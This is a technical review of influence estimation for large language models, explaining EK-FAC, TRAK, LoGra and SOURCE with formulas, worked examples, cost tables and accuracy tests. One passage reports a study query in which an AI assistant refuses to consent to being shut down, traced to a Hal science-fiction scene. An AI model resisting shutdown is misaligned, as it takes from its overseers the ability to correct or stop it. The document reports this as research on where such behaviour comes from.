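# Cheaper and More Faithful Influence Estimation for Large Language Models since 2023: LoGra, SOURCE and Later Methods

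## Influence estimation in 2023: EK-FAC and TRAK

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. For a large language model, the examples are passages of text, and the behaviour, called the query, may be an answer the model gave or its loss on some passage. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Researchers use attribution to find out where a model's behaviours come from. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, also hope to use it to credit the people who wrote the data.

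Leave-one-out retraining measures how much a training example affects a model's output on a query by deleting the example, retraining from scratch on the rest, and comparing the outputs. It needs one training run per example, and a single pretraining run of a large model already costs millions of dollars, so nobody does it for sizable language models. Influence estimation tries to predict the result from the one model already trained. In 2023 the two leading methods for large networks were TRAK and influence functions with a curvature approximation called EK-FAC. Both start from a formula that Hampel introduced into robust statistics in 1974 and that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017.

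### The influence formula

Write θ for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples. Suppose that training has reached the exact minimum of J. The gradient of J, the vector of its slopes with respect to each weight, is zero there: the examples pull the weights in different directions and the pulls cancel. Now remove one example. Its pull was g/N, where g is the gradient of its own loss, and without it the weights settle at a new minimum a little way off. How far off depends on how sharply J curves, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, describes that curvature. A Newton step, which jumps to the bottom of the parabola that best fits the loss nearby, gives

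change in weights ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ g

A second approximation carries this change over to the query. If q is the gradient of the query output with respect to the weights, then

change in query output ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The factor 1/N is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. When the query output is a loss, a positive score means that the example helped, because the loss would have been higher without it.

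A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose the weight θ is fitted to N data points by minimizing the average loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean of the points, and H equals 1. The formula predicts that removing the point x shifts the mean by (θ − x)/N, while the true shift is (θ − x)/(N − 1). With 1,000 points, the error is 0.1% of the true shift.

Neural networks are less obliging. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. There are also conceptual troubles, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out. A large network usually has many equally good minima, in which case H has no inverse. And developers stop training before it reaches any minimum, so H may have negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in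 which the loss curves downward. (An eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along it.)

The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation G and add damping. G treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights around the current point and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the standard language-modelling loss, G has no negative eigenvalues, but some can still be zero, so practitioners add a small constant λ, the damping, to every eigenvalue. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse divides its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue plus λ. When λ is much larger than the eigenvalues, the curvature has almost no effect, and the score is approximately proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

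Following earlier work by Bae and others, Grosse and colleagues interpret the repaired formula as an approximation to the proximal Bregman response function, which is more local than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This function describes how the final weights change when the emphasis on one example changes, with a penalty for any drift in the weights or in the model's outputs on the training data. They leave open how well this local response reflects what training would have done, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside the network.

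### EK-FAC

G is as large as H, so earlier work used an iterative solver called LiSSA to avoid inverting the matrix directly. LiSSA could need thousands of steps for each query, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient computation. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues replaced the solver with EK-FAC, an approximation that George and others had devised in 2018 for optimisation.

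A linear layer with M inputs and P outputs multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix to produce an output vector. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, yields a vector δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that joins input i to output j is aᵢδⱼ. So a and δ, which have M + P entries in total, determine all M × P entries of the layer's gradient. This gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ, formed by multiplying each entry of a by the whole of δ.

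The layer's block of G is the average over the data of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ), where δ comes from labels sampled from the model's own predictions. K-FAC, which EK-FAC extends, assumes that a and δ vary independently, so it can average aaᵀ and δδᵀ separately. This gives two covariance matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients, and K-FAC uses A ⊗ S in place of the block. It also ignores interactions between layers. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the layer has 67 million weights and its exact block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have 285 million.

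The Kronecker product of any eigenvector of A and any eigenvector of S is an eigenvector of A ⊗ S, so decomposing the two small matrices gives all M × P eigenvectors. K-FAC takes the curvature along each one to be the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues, which is right only if the independence assumption holds. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, including any errors in them, but replaces each product with a corrected eigenvalue, the average squared component of the gradient along that eigenvector. To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient, one rotates the gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each coordinate by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back.

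Transformers add a complication because a layer processes many tokens (word fragments) per passage, and the passage's gradient is a sum over them. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent and used the true sums only for the corrected eigenvalues. Memory is still a problem, since the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues for the layer described above take up 5.25 times as much space as its weights.

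"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and most of its experiments scanned at least 10 million training sequences. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences had little in common with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the crew must leave behind a computer named Hal.

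Accuracy was harder to establish because retraining was infeasible, so they compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched this function nearly as well as LiSSA in a fraction of the running time, and both matched it better than the gradient dot product did. These results are good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian well, but little evidence that its estimates predict the effects of retraining.

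They also left out the attention layers and analysed only the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that hold most of a transformer's weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this shortcut on a language model with about 1.6 million analysed weights. Dropping attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper treats this loss as minor, which seems to understate it, although attention held a quarter of the weights and accounted for only 14.5% of the influence.

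### TRAK

EK-FAC approximates a huge matrix. Park and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, instead shrank the gradients until the matrix was small enough to invert outright.

Their method first treats the network near its final weights as linear in those weights. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, in which the features of an example are the entries of its gradient. Here the gradient is that of the model's output, the log-odds of the correct answer. Next, the method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces its n entries to k, typically a few thousand. Dot products between the shortened vectors stay close to the original ones if k is large enough. For logistic regression there is a known one-step Newton formula for leaving out an example, and in the small space it leads to

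score = φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ_q and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the query and of training example i, Φ stacks those of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i. This is the influence formula again. The k × k matrix ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian, and the factor 1 − pᵢ turns the gradient of the output into the gradient of the loss, up to sign. An example that the model already predicts with certainty gets no influence.

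The scores from one model are noisy, so TRAK averages over several models, each with its own random projection and each trained on a random half of the data. It then sets small scores to zero. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found that averaging over ten models instead of using one greatly improved both TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions.

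TRAK has a practical advantage over EK-FAC when queries keep arriving. Its projected training gradients do not depend on the query, so one can compute them once, store them and reuse them. Full gradients are too large to store this way. A single one takes 16 GB in half precision for a model with 8 billion weights, according to Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. A gradient projected to 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB in the same format.

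### Scoring a method against retraining

Park and colleagues also introduced the test that most later papers report, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random subsets of the training data, each often half of the full set, retrains the model on each subset and records the model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up its scores for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their ranks.

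Suppose there are four training examples, a to d, and a method scores their contributions to the log-probability of the model's answer at +5, +2, +1 and −1. The tester retrains on four subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 7 | 1 | −1.2 | 2 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | −0.9 | 1 |
| b, d | 1 | 3 | −2.0 | 3 |
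| c, d | 0 | 4 | −2.6 | 4 |

The method has swapped the first two subsets, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and the Spearman formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect order would score 1, and random orders would average 0.

Real tests take much more work. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times with different random seeds. For GPT-2, a language model with some 120 million weights, that meant 500 fine-tuning runs. Needing this many runs limits the LDS to small models.

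The top-k removal test uses only the top of a method's ranking. Researchers delete the k examples that the method ranks as most influential, retrain the model, and measure how much the query output changes. With k = 1, they would delete a for the method in the table and c for a method that ranked c first. The method whose deletion changed the output more would score better. For classifiers, Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that the model classified correctly and counted how many it misclassified after the deletion and retraining. The two tests can disagree, since a method may rank most of the data well but miss the few most influential examples.

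Leave-one-out retraining gives the quantity that the formula sets out to predict, but it is hard to test against because removing one example rarely changes much. Two runs on identical data differ because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, and this variation is often larger than the effect of a single deletion. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, on their 52-billion-weight model, adding a copy of one sequence would rarely raise the log-probability of a whole completion by more than 0.1. When Bae and colleagues ran the LDS with subsets that lacked only one example, the correlations of all methods fell sharply. A low score on such a target may reflect a bad method or a noisy measurement, and there is no easy way to tell which. Averaging over many retrainings helps but requires even more computation. Some earlier work avoided full retraining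 by continuing from the final weights without the example, but if the model has not converged, this may mostly measure the effect of the extra training.

### What the 2023 methods could not do

EK-FAC made the inverse fast to compute, which left the training gradients as the main computational burden. Searching the whole corpus for influential passages requires a gradient for every passage, which Choe and colleagues equate to roughly one pass of training, often costing more than $1 million. They developed LoGra to avoid repeating this computation. Grosse and colleagues had two workarounds. They could shortlist 10,000 sequences by word overlap with the query, but this hides the kind of abstract connections that made the Hal scene interesting. Or they could compress the query gradients, hold hundreds of them in memory and compare them all with each training gradient during one scan. This works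 well for queries known in advance, but any later query needs a new scan. Saving the full training gradients didn't help, because reading them from disk took longer than recomputing them.

TRAK avoids the repeated scans, but its projection matrix, which has n × k entries, is hard to store. For a model with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, the matrix takes up more than a terabyte. Choe and colleagues calculate 128 TB for 8 billion weights and k of about 4,000. TRAK's software has a custom routine that eases this storage problem, but the software must still hold each example's full gradient in memory before projecting it, and the multiplication usually takes more compute than the backpropagation that produced the gradient. Users therefore choose a small k.

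That choice reduces accuracy. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's top-ranked example was the true top example in 68% of cases at k = 1,350 but in only 26% at k = 450. The linear approximation reduced accuracy far less, and its lists of top examples still overlapped with the true ones by 75 to 80%. However, Park and colleagues found that the LDS falls again when k increases beyond a certain point.

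Reducing the computation would not by itself make the estimates faithful. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that EK-FAC scores correlate only modestly with the results of retraining, and that there is no simple way to correct EK-FAC's error with more computation. Some of the inaccuracy comes from the formula, which both EK-FAC and TRAK evaluate at the final weights as if training had converged there, so neither accounts for the learning rate, the optimiser or the point in training at which an example appeared.

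EK-FAC and TRAK also cannot separate one stage of training from another, a gap that SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, addresses. A model trained on one dataset and then on a second may have partly forgotten the first by the end, in which case its weights are no longer optimal for the first dataset. To run TRAK and influence functions in this setting, Bae and colleagues had to pool the two datasets and treat them as if the model had learned them together. Chat assistants are trained in stages like this, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning, so Grosse and colleagues analyzed only pretrained models. They could study how a model became able to produce a refusal to be shut down, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gives that response rather than another.

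## LoGra (May 2024): storing small projected gradients

Choe and colleagues published LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, in May 2024. Like TRAK, it stores projected gradients for reuse, but it replaces TRAK's enormous projection matrix with two small ones for each layer.

### Projecting the two factors

For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is a ⊗ δ, the Kronecker product of the layer's input and its output gradient. For a passage it is the sum over tokens:

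g = Σₜ aₜ ⊗ δₜ

LoGra uses a projection matrix that is itself a Kronecker product, P = P_in ⊗ P_out. Applying such a matrix to a ⊗ δ gives the same result as applying P_in to a, applying P_out to δ, and then multiplying the two short vectors together. So

P g = Σₜ (P_in aₜ) ⊗ (P_out δₜ)

The forward pass already computes every aₜ, and the backward pass every δₜ. The full gradient never has to be held in memory.

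A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If LoGra keeps 64 numbers on each side, the projected gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. A dense projection to the same size would need a matrix of 4,096 × 16.8 million, or about 69 billion entries, while P_in and P_out have 64 × 4,096 entries each, about 524,000 together. LoGra also needs fewer multiplications. Forming the full gradient takes 16.8 million per token, while shortening the two vectors and multiplying them together takes about 528,000.

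Choe and colleagues get ordinary training software to do this with an add-on modelled on LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that attaches small trainable matrices to a frozen layer. Beside each linear layer they place three small layers in sequence: P_in, a 64 × 64 matrix B, and the transpose of P_out. B starts as all zeros, so the add-on doesn't change the model's output. But the gradient of the loss with respect to B is the projected gradient, and backpropagation computes it without further code. Two earlier methods, DataInf and LESS, had also used LoRA to make influence easier to compute, but only for models being fine-tuned.

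One pass over the corpus fills the store. The same pass computes, for each layer, the average of (Pg)(Pg)ᵀ over the training passages. This is the projected version of F, the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ and stands in for the Hessian. A query then needs one gradient computation of its own, after which its score with training passage i is

score = (P g_q)ᵀ (P F Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (P gᵢ)

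summed over the layers. The matrix to invert has 4,096 rows in the example, few enough to invert directly, so LoGra doesn't need EK-FAC's assumption that a and δ vary independently. It does limit how much one can keep. With 256 numbers on each side the matrix would have 4.3 billion entries per layer, as Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, point out.

P_in and P_out can be random or chosen by principal component analysis (PCA). The PCA version uses the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two covariance matrices, so the projection keeps the directions in which K-FAC estimates the highest curvature.

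Choe and colleagues also released LogIX, software that attaches to a user's existing training code and records gradients as the code computes them. It writes them to disk while the GPU works on the next batch. Its maintainers, logix-project, advertise compression of 1,000 to 100,000 times and support for the Hugging Face and PyTorch Lightning libraries. LogIX is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, and its page still carries a warning that it is under active development.

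### Accuracy on small models

Choe and colleagues ran both the LDS and the top-k removal test on three models small enough to retrain many times: a three-layer network on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For GPT-2, the removal test measured how much worse the model predicted 50 test sequences after retraining without their most influential training passages.

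LoGra performed slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other baselines, which were TRAK, the gradient dot product, and the similarity of the model's internal representations. Choe and colleagues ran TRAK only on the image tasks, not on WikiText. They also limited the comparison to methods that use a single final model, so TRAK ran without the ensemble it normally averages over.

The LoGra paper gives two reasons for the method's good results: LoGra can use a larger projection than TRAK, and it inverts the projected curvature matrix without a Kronecker approximation. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) supports the second reason. It used retraining to measure how much each curvature approximation reduced the accuracy of influence estimates. The Kronecker factorisation reduced accuracy the most, and EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues recovered only part of the loss. Still, LoGra scored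 below EK-FAC, so what it gained by avoiding the Kronecker approximation did not make up for what it lost elsewhere, presumably in the projection.

PCA beat random projection on the two image tasks but did relatively poorly on WikiText. Choe and colleagues suspect their implementation was the cause, because it treated the transformer as a plain network and ignored that it applies the same weights at every token. They therefore used random projection for the large language models.

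The large-model runs also kept only 64 numbers per side, or 4,096 per layer, to save disk space, while the accuracy tests kept 128 per side, or 16,384 per layer. Hu and colleagues measured LoGra on GPT-2 and WikiText and found that its LDS rose from 0.119 to 0.182 to 0.234 as the projection grew from 256 to 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per layer, with no sign of leveling off. The published accuracy results therefore probably overstate the accuracy of the version of LoGra that anyone would run on an 8-billion-weight model.

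### Cost on Llama3-8B

The large test used Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On one A100 GPU, EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of query and training passage per second and LoGra scored 79,004, hence the headline claim of a 6,500-fold gain in throughput. Choe and colleagues repeat this figure, along with a fivefold saving in GPU memory, in the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

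The 6,500-fold speedup compares runs with different batch sizes. EK-FAC handled 4 queries at a time, which already filled 75 GB of memory, and LoGra handled 256. With 4 queries at a time, LoGra scored about 1,600 pairs per second, 131 times EK-FAC's rate, so a user with only 4 queries would not get the full 6,500-fold gain. The larger batch is still an advantage of LoGra, because only its small gradients let it hold 256 queries at once.

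Neither ratio counts the cost of building the store. At the measured speed of 4,696 tokens per second, logging a billion tokens takes 59 GPU-hours. Choe and colleagues put the cost of 256 queries with EK-FAC at 11,300 GPU-hours, which implies about 1.94 million training passages, and the remaining costs follow from the measured speeds:

| GPU-hours for | EK-FAC | LoGra, store already built | LoGra, including the store |
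|---|---|---|---|
| 4 queries | 177 | 1.3 | 60 |
| 256 queries | 11,300 | 1.7 | 61 |

Including the time to build its gradient store, LoGra takes about 1/185 as many GPU-hours as EK-FAC for the first 256 queries and about a third as many for the first 4. These figures omit the time to fit EK-FAC's own matrices. Fitting them on the whole billion tokens would add about 820 GPU-hours, but a sample would be enough because the matrices are averages.

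The 11,300 hours are also based on 64 scans of the corpus, one for every 4 queries. The comparison leaves out a method Grosse and colleagues had already demonstrated, which compresses query gradients so that hundreds of them can share a single scan. Someone who knew all 256 queries in advance might have answered them with EK-FAC in not much more than the 177 hours of one scan, which would bring LoGra's advantage back down to about threefold. LoGra is much faster for queries that come later, because once the store exists, a new batch of 4 takes 1.3 hours instead of 177.

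LoGra takes almost as long to answer 4 queries as 256, which suggests that it spends most of the time reading from disk. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also identify loading stored gradients as the main delay in methods of this kind. LoGra's stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, or about 1.8 MB per passage, compared with 16 GB for a full gradient. EK-FAC's matrices took up 89 GB. At the prices Choe and colleagues quote, roughly $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for a GPU, keeping LoGra's gradients costs about $76 a month, while 11,300 GPU-hours cost $45,000.

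Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a billion tokens is less than 0.01% of that corpus. At the same rates, a store of projected gradients for the whole corpus would take up about 52 petabytes and need nearly 890,000 GPU-hours to build. Choe and colleagues considered 100 billion tokens feasible for anyone with a petabyte of disk.

### What LoGra retrieved

Ranking passages by raw influence tends to put odd passages at the top, because their very large gradients give them high scores for almost any query. This problem is worse for language models than for most other models, because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens and a few badly predicted tokens can dominate it. Choe and colleagues therefore used ℓ-RelatIF, a normalised score that divides each passage's influence by the square root of its influence on itself. If one passage's gradient points the same way as another's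 but is ten times as large, its influence and the square root of its self-influence are both ten times as large, so the two passages get the same normalised score.

Normalising changes what the score measures, because it lowers the score of a passage that strongly affects every answer, even if deleting that passage would change the answer being studied more than deleting any other. Researchers still need to use judgment after normalising. When Hu and colleagues ran a related method on Llama-3.1-8B, they filtered out error messages, character codes and repetitive text, and then picked the most relevant passages from the top ten.

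With the normalised score, many of the results for Llama3-8B looked sensible. When the model was asked how to improve data privacy, it listed measures, and the top passage described the privacy principles that the US National Security Agency applies to personal data. For a comic strip about a software engineer, the top passage was fan fiction with similar morning small talk. Other results were failures. For a tweet about environmental degradation, the top passage advertised a safe-driving contest in Seattle.

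Pythia-1.4B, a smaller open model, did much worse. Its answer about American healthcare ended in a garbled web address, and two of the three top passages were long strings of image links. For a question about the pros and cons of household robots, the top passage reported the sentencing in a murder case.

Choe and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor matches. An incoherent answer may have a gradient that carries little meaning, and the billion-token sample may contain nothing relevant. A model trained briefly on messy text may also still be learning patterns such as email addresses, so passages full of them do help it. Or the passages may matter through features that people cannot perceive. The last two explanations could account for almost any result, and only retraining could distinguish them from error. The good matches also need to be tested by retraining, since an ordinary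 text search might link a privacy question to a privacy document too. Choe and colleagues also assume that most of OpenWebText was in Llama 3's training data, so some of the passages may never have influenced the model.

### How much a projection can discard

LoGra keeps 4,096 of the 16.8 million numbers in the example layer's gradient. Choe and colleagues defend this by comparing projection with damping. Let σᵢ be the curvature along the i-th eigenvector. When F stands in for the Hessian, σᵢ is also the average squared component of the training gradients along that eigenvector, so a typical component has size √σᵢ. Write the training gradient's component as √σᵢ cᵢ and the query's as √σᵢ dᵢ. If query gradients resemble training gradients, cᵢ and dᵢ are typically around 1 in size, and the influence formula becomes

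influence = Σᵢ [σᵢ / (σᵢ + λ)] cᵢ dᵢ

The fraction is close to 1 where the curvature is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. Damping already reduces the contribution of low-curvature directions, so a projection that drops them should lose little.

That reasoning suits PCA, which aims to keep the high-curvature directions, but a random projection mixes all directions together and needs a different justification. The reasoning also depends on λ being large enough to suppress the directions that the projection drops. Wang and colleagues computed influence on MNIST and FashionMNIST using only directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, and the LDS fell substantially when they kept only the high-curvature ones. Their damping was 10⁻⁴ and their thresholds ran up to 10⁻¹, so the higher thresholds removed directions that damping leaves largely intact. A larger λ would have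 suppressed those directions and made the projection look harmless, but the damping would then have lost the same information.

Researchers had usually justified random projections with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projection roughly preserves distances between vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that influence depends on the inverse of a matrix, and that projection changes the matrix before it is inverted. They instead prove how large the projection dimension k must be.

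Without damping, the projected score is exact for all training gradients only if k is at least the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions among those gradients. In a large network, the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so exact scores in the Llama test could require almost 2 million numbers per layer.

With damping, k need only grow with the effective dimension:

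d_λ = Σᵢ σᵢ / (σᵢ + λ)

The effective dimension, d_λ, is the sum of the fractions in the previous formula. If F has eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1, plus another thousand of 0.001, and λ is 1, then the rank is 1,003 but the effective dimension is only 3.4. With high probability, a k proportional to d_λ/ε² keeps the error below a fraction ε of a scale set by the two gradients' undamped self-influence. Hu and colleagues also construct cases in which a smaller k fails for Gaussian projections.

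LoGra's factored projection needs a larger total k than a dense projection because P_in and P_out must each meet the accuracy requirement separately. The total k grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error takes 16 times as many numbers instead of 4 times as many. The proof assumes that the curvature is a Kronecker product, but LoGra works with the unfactored matrix, so the result is only a guide to LoGra's behaviour.

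New queries are another source of error because their gradients may point partly in directions that no training gradient has. That part of a query's gradient contributes nothing to the exact score, but with a random projection some of it leaks into the estimated score. The theorem that bounds this leakage again requires k to be on the order of the rank, even with damping. The leakage fell quickly as k grew in the experiments, but the experiments used image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each.

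On those classifiers, the projection error began to fall once k reached roughly d_λ, and a k of 10 to 100 times d_λ was enough to approach the best LDS. Stronger damping made the projection more accurate, but the LDS peaked at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing λ by its LDS, then making k large enough for that λ. Choosing λ this way is infeasible for a large language model because computing the LDS requires retraining. Their theorems compare projected influence only with unprojected influence, so even a perfect projection would keep all the errors of the influence formula itself.

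## SOURCE (May 2024) and later work on accuracy

LoGra made influence functions more efficient to compute but kept their formula, including the assumption that training has converged. In the same month, Bae and colleagues published SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), which drops that assumption. SOURCE approximates unrolling, an older technique that follows an example's effect through the training steps.

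### Unrolling

Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way to train a neural network, takes a batch of B examples at each step, averages their gradients, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far. Suppose an example with gradient g is in the batch at step k. Without it, the weights after that step would have differed by (η/B) g. This difference changes as training goes on, because each new gradient depends on where the weights are. If the weights differ by d, the next gradient differs by about Hd, where H is the Hessian of the next batch's loss, so one step later the difference is (I − ηH) d. Carrying on to the last step, T, gives

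change in final weights ≈ (η/B) (I − ηH_T) ··· (I − ηHₖ₊₁) g

An example contributes one such term for each batch it appears in. The estimated influence is the dot product of the sum of these terms with the query gradient.

Unrolling doesn't require the weights to have reached a minimum, and its estimate depends on the learning rate and on when the example appeared. But each H in the chain is computed at that step's weights, so exact unrolling needs all the intermediate weights. Storing them for a 10,000-step run of GPT-2, which has 120 million weights, would take about 4.8 TB in single precision. As far as Bae and colleagues knew when SOURCE appeared, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 weights.

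One earlier shortcut was to unroll only the last epoch (pass through the data), which misses examples that mattered before then. Another, Hydra, sets every H to zero, so a difference in the weights stays the same size after it arises.

### From steps to segments

SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments. Within each segment, it assumes that the gradients and Hessians are stationary, meaning that they may fluctuate from step to step but their averages stay the same, and that the fluctuations are independent. It also averages over the random choice of batches, so it doesn't require a record of exactly when each example appeared. With N examples in the dataset and B in each batch, an example appears in B/N of the batches on average, and its expected contribution to each update is (η/N) g, where η is the learning rate and g is the example's gradient.

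Let K be the number of steps in a segment, η the average learning rate, and σ the curvature along one eigenvector of the average Hessian. Along that eigenvector, each step multiplies an existing difference by 1 − ησ. Over the whole segment this comes to

(1 − ησ)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKσ)

which is the fraction of earlier influence that the segment retains. Meanwhile the example keeps adding new pushes, and the later ones have less time to decay. Adding them up gives a geometric series:

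η [1 + (1 − ησ) + ··· + (1 − ησ)ᴷ⁻¹] ≈ (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

This factor, multiplied by the example's average gradient and divided by N, is what the segment itself contributes. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the two factors take these values:

| Curvature σ | Earlier influence retained | Factor for influence added | Undamped inverse, 1/σ | Damped inverse, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
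| 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |

At σ = 1 the weights have enough time to settle, so SOURCE agrees with the undamped influence function. At σ = 0.01 the new minimum is 100 units away and the weights cover less than a tenth of that distance in 100 steps, but the undamped influence function counts all 100 units as the example's effect.

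The last column shows that a damped inverse behaves much like SOURCE's factor if the damping is λ = 1/(ηK). Influence functions are therefore roughly the one-segment case of SOURCE, except that SOURCE averages the Hessian and gradients over the segment instead of taking them at the end. Damping had been a numerical fix that users tuned by hand or set by a rule, such as the tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer that Grosse and colleagues used. In the derivation of SOURCE, damping accounts for the limited time that training had to move the weights.

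With several segments, one computes what the example's own segment adds and multiplies it by the retained fractions of all later segments. For a model trained on one dataset and then on another, the influence of an example from the first dataset is

(1/N₁) qᵀ S₂ r₁

where q is the query gradient, N₁ is the size of the first dataset, r₁ is the first segment's factor applied to the example's gradient, and S₂ is the matrix that applies exp(−ηKσ) along each eigenvector of the second segment's Hessian. The second stage erases influence in directions where its own loss curves sharply and leaves the rest nearly intact. This is forgetting, written as a formula.

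In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the Hessians because EK-FAC already provides the eigenvectors and eigenvalues needed to apply the two functions. SOURCE needs adjustments for other training algorithms. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, which changes the matrix in the exponential to one that EK-FAC can't easily handle. For AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Bae and colleagues used a diagonal approximation for the exponential, so SOURCE is cruder on language models than on the simple networks in the derivation.

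### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models ranging from a small network with 560,000 weights to GPT-2, normally with six checkpoints grouped into three segments. They computed the LDS, the rank correlation with actual retraining, over 100 random halves of the data. On FashionMNIST the scores were:

| Method | One training run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
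| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

TracIn, a method from 2020, sums gradient dot products over several checkpoints and ignores curvature. TracIn and Hydra both did poorly, which suggests that using information from throughout training helps little without a decent Hessian approximation.

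Some of SOURCE's lead over influence functions may come from more sensible damping, which influence functions could also have used without extra computation. Bae and colleagues set the damping for influence functions to 10⁻⁸ to match TRAK, which uses none. The corresponding term in SOURCE is 1/(ηK), and their reported settings for FashionMNIST imply a value of about 0.005 for each segment, roughly half a million times larger. Damping is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because SOURCE typically does better with three segments than with one.

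SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumption of convergence fails. In one pair of tests, the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. Another pair of tests used models trained in two stages. In one, a network learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to attribute its behaviour on the 30-degree digits to images from the first stage. SOURCE again did best. In these settings, a single run of SOURCE usually did better than the other methods averaged over ten runs.

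Linear models are useful for testing the effect of convergence because their exact optimum can be computed. On these models, SOURCE's advantage over influence functions was large after a few epochs and shrank with further training. At the exact optimum, influence functions predicted retraining well, even for the removal of a single example. This is consistent with the theory, in which SOURCE's factor approaches 1/σ as ηK grows. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, proved a more general version for neural networks. If the learning rate decays suitably and the weights settle quickly enough into a local minimum, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is flat. In their small regression test, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and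 the part in flat directions had little effect.

When Bae and colleagues averaged over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10 image classification with ResNet-9. In the top-k removal test on that classifier, however, deleting the images SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than deleting those ranked highest by any other method.

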